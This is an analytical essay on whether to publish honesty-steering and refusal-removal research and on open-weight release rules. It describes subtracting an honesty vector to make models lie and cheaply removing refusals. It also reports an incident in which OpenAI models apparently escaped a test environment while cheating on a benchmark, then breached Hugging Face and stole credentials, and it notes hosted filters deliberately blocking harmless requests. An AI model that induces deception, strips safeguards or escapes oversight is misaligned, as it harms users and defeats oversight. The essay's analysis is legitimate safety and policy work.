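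The discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* was about faster AI progress rather than deliberate misuse, but several arguments in the comments also apply to honesty directions. One commenter thought publishing was clearly good because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on making AI more capable, so the smaller field had more to gain. Nobody knows how many auditors or deceivers would use an honesty direction, but auditors probably gain more from it, since deceivers have easier methods.

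Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate safe insights from dangerous ones in advance: "I think it's all one tech tree". This is almost literally true of honesty directions, because the protective vector and the harmful one differ only by a minus sign. Researchers can't publish one part of the method and circulate the rest privately, though they may still be able to make that choice for individual results. A third comment made a similar distinction about physics, where withholding a specific finding relevant to a bomb made sense but withholding physics in general did not.

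Participants also disagreed about how much would be lost through secrecy. One thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing compared with sharing work inside a small group. Others replied that interpretability tools improve through many small changes by many users, which secrecy would prevent. Later work on honesty steering favours the reply, since Herbster and colleagues got much better results by changing what they thought published studies had done badly.

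### Arguments for publishing

Lie detection is the most direct benefit. Hobbhahn himself later co-authored a study of it with Goldowsky-Dill and others. According to Huan and colleagues' summary, the study's linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Huan and colleagues also list weaknesses, including that the probes may respond to text about deception instead of deception itself. Outside researchers need the method to find faults like this one, and keeping it private would leave companies relying on detectors that few people had checked. These are reasons to publish the method, although a sceptic could say that such a detector is too unreliable to justify publishing a way to cause lies.

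A second argument for publication is that the methods are useful for audits. Herbster and colleagues are about 90% confident that their methods work very well for audits before deployment, and about 60% confident that a vector from the original model still works after realistic fine-tuning. The best objection is that professional auditors could receive the methods privately. That might work for a few leading models, but the people who could examine thousands of altered copies are scattered and mostly don't know one another.

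Keeping these methods private also favours whoever already controls a model. The developer of the tool for removing refusal told NPR that restricting unrestricted models to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". That argument is contestable as a defence of models that help with crimes, but it is more persuasive as a case for publishing honesty methods. A company can subtract an honesty vector from its own hosted model without telling anyone, and outsiders who have never heard of the method would not know to ask about it.

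Defenders also need the same knowledge as attackers. DDO's developers could design their decoy only because they knew how attackers estimate the refusal direction. The delay before this defense appeared weakens the argument. Attackers could use the refusal paper at once, but DDO appeared 27 months later, in the same week that Voss (2026) reported on it in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*.

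### Arguments for restraint

The strongest reason for caution is that a method that now needs an expert's judgement may later be automated and take only a few minutes, as happened with removing refusal. Researchers who publish such a method are partly responsible for its automation, although the usual defence is that the toolmaker makes that decision. Arditi and colleagues had shown that removing refusal worked and had released code, so toolmakers had good reason to think automating it would be worth the effort. A better argument for publishing honesty methods is that few people want a dishonest model, so a tool for making one would lack the hobbyists who spread the refusal-removal tool.

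Publication is also irreversible, whereas researchers who withhold a result can still publish it if they later decide that it is safe. This justifies more caution about new results than about familiar ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues described adding and subtracting an honesty vector, so leaving the equation out of a paper now keeps nothing secret. Waiting can also do harm, since people may rely on a dishonest model that an auditor could have exposed with the published method.

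### Four ways to publish

Full release includes the paper, the code, the vectors and sometimes the altered models. It gives critics the most to check and lets auditors start immediately. Most of the added risk comes from the altered models, because people can run them without knowing how to steer a model. Other researchers can use altered models, such as Ackerman's dishonesty-tuned ones, to test lie detectors, and sharing them on request would preserve most of that benefit.

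A team can describe the method and withhold the finished vectors. This achieves little when the method is a few lines of linear algebra, because a reader can run a public model on a few dozen examples and recompute a vector. Writing good examples and finding the right layer are harder. Withholding the examples and the choice of layer would slow imitators more, but it would probably hurt auditors most, because a deceiver can settle for a rougher direction than an auditor can.

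Security researchers often report a software flaw privately and wait for the vendor to fix it before they publish. This works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Arditi and colleagues would have had to wait more than two years for DDO. Nobody has tested a comparable defence for honesty, so a delay for honesty methods would have no clear end. A short delay makes sense if a developer is about to release a model and can still change it.

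Giving access only to vetted researchers works best for things that outsiders can't easily rebuild, such as the particular vectors and test questions an auditor uses, rather than the basic method. An opponent who had those vectors and questions could train a dishonest copy of the model to pass the audit, so keeping them secret protects the audit even though the method is widely known. MASK's developers keep some of their examples private for a similar reason.

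Some future results would deserve more restraint than anything published so far. Suppose a team found a way to steer a model so that it lies consistently on one subject, stays truthful elsewhere and escapes known detectors. That method would remove most of the disadvantages that now make a vector unattractive to someone who wants a model to deceive. The team could show the result to developers and auditors first, as Hobbhahn and Chan proposed for a different danger. This could give them time to prepare, because other people could not yet reconstruct the method from earlier papers.

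## Rules and norms for releasing open weights

Releasing a model's weights enables everything that anyone can later do with them, whereas researchers who publish a method can withhold parts of it. The European Union has binding rules on open-weight releases. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements, and Chinese rules focus mainly on content.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, including large language models. Every developer of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source releases from this last requirement if the weights, architecture and usage information are public.

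The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code therefore encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. It also asks for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which is a demanding standard for open weights because no defence in TamperBench withstood full-strength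 fine-tuning.

The rules rarely apply to people who modify models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs a few dollars and falls far below that threshold. Training a dishonesty vector into the weights would too, though laws against fraud could still apply.

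### The White House Accord and its deadlines

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the tests will determine which models count as "covered frontier models". In August leading companies agreed to a voluntary scheme under which they can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release.

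The administration did not plan to publish the scheme's terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that the scheme appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, it misses the Chinese releases that most worry Washington. Some open-weight developers dislike the exclusion too, because customers might prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

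The government has acted more forcefully on hosted models. In June it used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The Stack reports that Anthropic released both again on 30 June with stronger safeguards. Neither a government nor a developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

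The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
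- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, according to Stan's earlier article, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

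Mascellino describes the accord as covering companies that train and deploy frontier models, and mentions no exception for open weights. On that reading, Meta or Nvidia would have to monitor and audit an open-weight frontier model before releasing it. After release, the model would mostly run on other people's machines, where the company cannot monitor it. No Chinese developer has signed the accord.

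### Chinese rules and developers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. China may have added to the rules since.

Restricting what a model says about certain subjects can make it less honest, as in the censored Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied. A developer could comply with a rule about forbidden subjects and still release a model that does badly on an honesty test.

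Some Chinese developers have addressed the release decision. Z.ai did so in its framework with Concordia AI, and Moonshot did so by removing some hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Wright reports that Moonshot also began an internal investigation after outside researchers got two Kimi models to give instructions for making bioweapons.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI prepared its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It promised to test the model under its own safety framework and then delayed the release, citing safety. Özcan and colleagues, writing during the delay, thought this could set a useful precedent but noted that the test was voluntary and the framework was internal.

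OpenAI published its results that August in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers assumed that an attacker would alter gpt-oss, so they did so first, training it to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges with coding tools.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology it may have been slightly ahead of the open-weight models then available. But the researchers judged that it did not substantially advance what people could already do, and OpenAI released the weights.

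OpenAI's pre-release test is much better than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it covers what a downloader can turn the model into. But it only sets a lower bound on the danger, because attackers can keep trying for years after the release with better tools and training data.

The outcome also depends on which company does the testing. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek released R1 with few restrictions even though it scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but outsiders could not tell without a common test.

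### The July 2026 dispute

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public dispute. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft, appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon had signed by August.

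Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their technology. On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace, but write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, that many outside researchers can find flaws a company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

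Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei instead wants mandatory tests for "cyber, biological, and alignment risks" before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He acknowledges that the requirement would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

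The two sides therefore agree on more than the dispute suggests. A company can oppose a ban and still support mandatory testing, which may explain why OpenAI signed the letter a few weeks after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). They disagree more about when to act. The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. But while a company can withdraw a hosted model that proves harmful, it cannot recall weights it has already released, which is a strong argument for testing them first. However, a mandatory test also gives whoever runs it the power to block a competitor, and the secrecy of the August scheme shows why smaller developers worry about this.

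They also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The answer probably differs by field, since software companies can often fix a flaw much faster. In the research on directions, open weights have helped both groups by giving auditors honesty steering and giving abliteration to people who want models without refusals.

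Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that closed-model companies benefit from scrutiny of their open competitors, and David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, has warned of "regulatory capture". The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* makes a similar accusation against Microsoft, which rents out computers that customers can use to run open models. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they do not show which side is right.

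Özcan and colleagues had earlier proposed a graded approach, in which "openness should be based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". Most models could stay open. For a model above a danger threshold, the developer could limit downloads of the weights to approved researchers, much as some medical databases restrict access to sensitive records, or let those researchers use the model in a closed environment. Some future models might be too dangerous to share in any of these ways.

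The proposal leaves the thresholds for others to set, and a single leak from an approved researcher would make the weights available to everyone. A closed environment would make such a leak less likely. It could also support much of the research on honesty directions if researchers could record and change activations without copying the weights. It would not help someone audit an altered copy published elsewhere.

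### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Advocates of openness got their best recent evidence from an incident earlier that month. An autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack.

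Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models. Its requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. This also kept the logs, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

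Hugging Face did not name the hosted models, and the problem may not have been a malfunction. The Stack reports that when Anthropic re-released its models in June, it said it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission".

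OpenAI then said that its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that the models had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. This supports the letter's point that closed models can also fail dangerously, since keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack.

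The case for openness is weaker than it first appears, however. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could solve the problem of blocked requests by approving security teams in advance and giving them models with looser filters. But a company would still have to send stolen credentials and other sensitive data to an outside provider during an attack. Running a model locally avoids this, which is the more durable argument for open weights.

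Attackers can download the same models and remove their refusals. The incident also provides little evidence about whether developers should open more capable models in future. Hugging Face did its forensic work with a model that was already public, and did not need access to the attacking models, at least one of which was an unreleased OpenAI model. Supporters of a new release should ask how much it adds to existing defences, just as critics ask how much harm it adds.

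### Whether release tests cover deception

These rules and tests mostly concern how much harm a model could help someone do. The June executive order is about hacking, OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking, and the accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. A test of dangerous capabilities would not show how easily someone could alter a model to lie to its users.

Some of the rules have broader headings that could include deception, and an auditor could reasonably test honesty under any of them. The accord calls for monitoring of "alignment", and Amodei's proposed tests cover alignment risks. The EU's code lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. But an ordinary honesty test examines the model as the developer ships it, so the result may be a poor guide to how an altered copy behaves.

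A developer of open weights would need to measure induced deception, meaning how often the model, after someone has altered it, lies to another person who has asked for the truth. Steering with an honesty direction is a convenient way to measure this because it needs no further training. The developer can also use the same direction to measure how far an auditor could push the model towards honesty.

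A model's rate of induced deception is useful when the developer compares it with the same measurement on models that people can already download. A high rate would not by itself be a good reason to withhold the model, since there are already easier ways to make models lie.

### A hypothetical release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is deciding whether to release the weights. The developer assumes that someone will remove the refusals within days, as happened with GLM-5.3, so it removes them from a copy itself and trains that copy further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It then measures honesty under steering in both directions and runs the same tests on the best open-weight model available. The figures in the table are fictional.

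| Measurement | New model | Best available model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks completed, as shipped | 6% | 9% |
| Hacking tasks completed, refusals removed | 36% | 27% |
| Lies, no steering | 4% | 12% |
| Lies, steered towards honesty | 2% | 5% |
| Lies, steered towards lying | 72% | 75% |
| Lies, random vector of the same size | 5% | 13% |
| Lies, instructed to lie | 90% | 94% |

The lie rates cover only questions the model can answer correctly. The user asks for the truth in every row except the last.

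As shipped, the new model completes fewer hacking tasks than the already available one because it refuses more of them, but without refusals its completion rate is 9 percentage points higher than the other model's. A developer who tested only the shipped version would have concluded that the new model was safer.

The honesty results support releasing the new model. Steering makes the new and older models lie at about the same rate, so release would add little to what a deceiver can already do. A random vector has almost no effect, so the direction matters. Without steering, the new model lies less, and moving a million such questions to it from the older model would reduce the number of lies from 120,000 to 40,000. Auditors could also make the new model slightly more honest still.

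The lie rates don't measure how convincing the lies are. A more capable model might deceive more people with the same number of lies, and the developer would need a separate experiment with human participants to find out. If the new model's lies proved much more persuasive, the dishonest direction would add to the risk even if the lie rates were similar.

Suppose the new and old models are equally persuasive, which leaves hacking as the main objection to releasing the new one. If attackers make 1,000 attempts with the new model instead of the old one, 90 more will succeed. If defenders make 10,000 attempts to find flaws in their own software, they will find 900 more. The added harm then equals the harm prevented if one successful attack does ten times as much harm as finding one flaw prevents.

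Better evidence could make every number in that calculation more accurate, but the developer would still have to weigh 80,000 fewer lies, most of them minor, against a small number of serious attacks on people who never chose to use the model. Two people could accept the same test results and still disagree about releasing it. One who wants the greatest total benefit might release it, while one who thinks protecting a few people from severe harm matters more than small benefits to many might refuse.

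Choosing whether to compare a new model with earlier releases or with a fixed limit also involves a value judgement. If four successive releases each add 9 points to the best available hacking score, the score rises from 27% to 63%, even though each developer can call its own model a modest advance. A fixed limit would prevent this drift. But if competitors ignore the limit, a developer who respects it gives up the benefits of release while others cause the harm anyway. Whether that developer should still hold back depends partly on whether developers are responsible only for the harm they add or also for taking part in harm that would happen without them.

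The developer could offer the model as a hosted service for three months before releasing the weights. Outside testers could look for dangers, and defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had the weights. During that time, outsiders could not ordinarily check the model's activations for dishonesty. If a competitor released a comparable model in the meantime, releasing this one would add less risk. If the testers found a serious problem, the developer could still keep the weights private.
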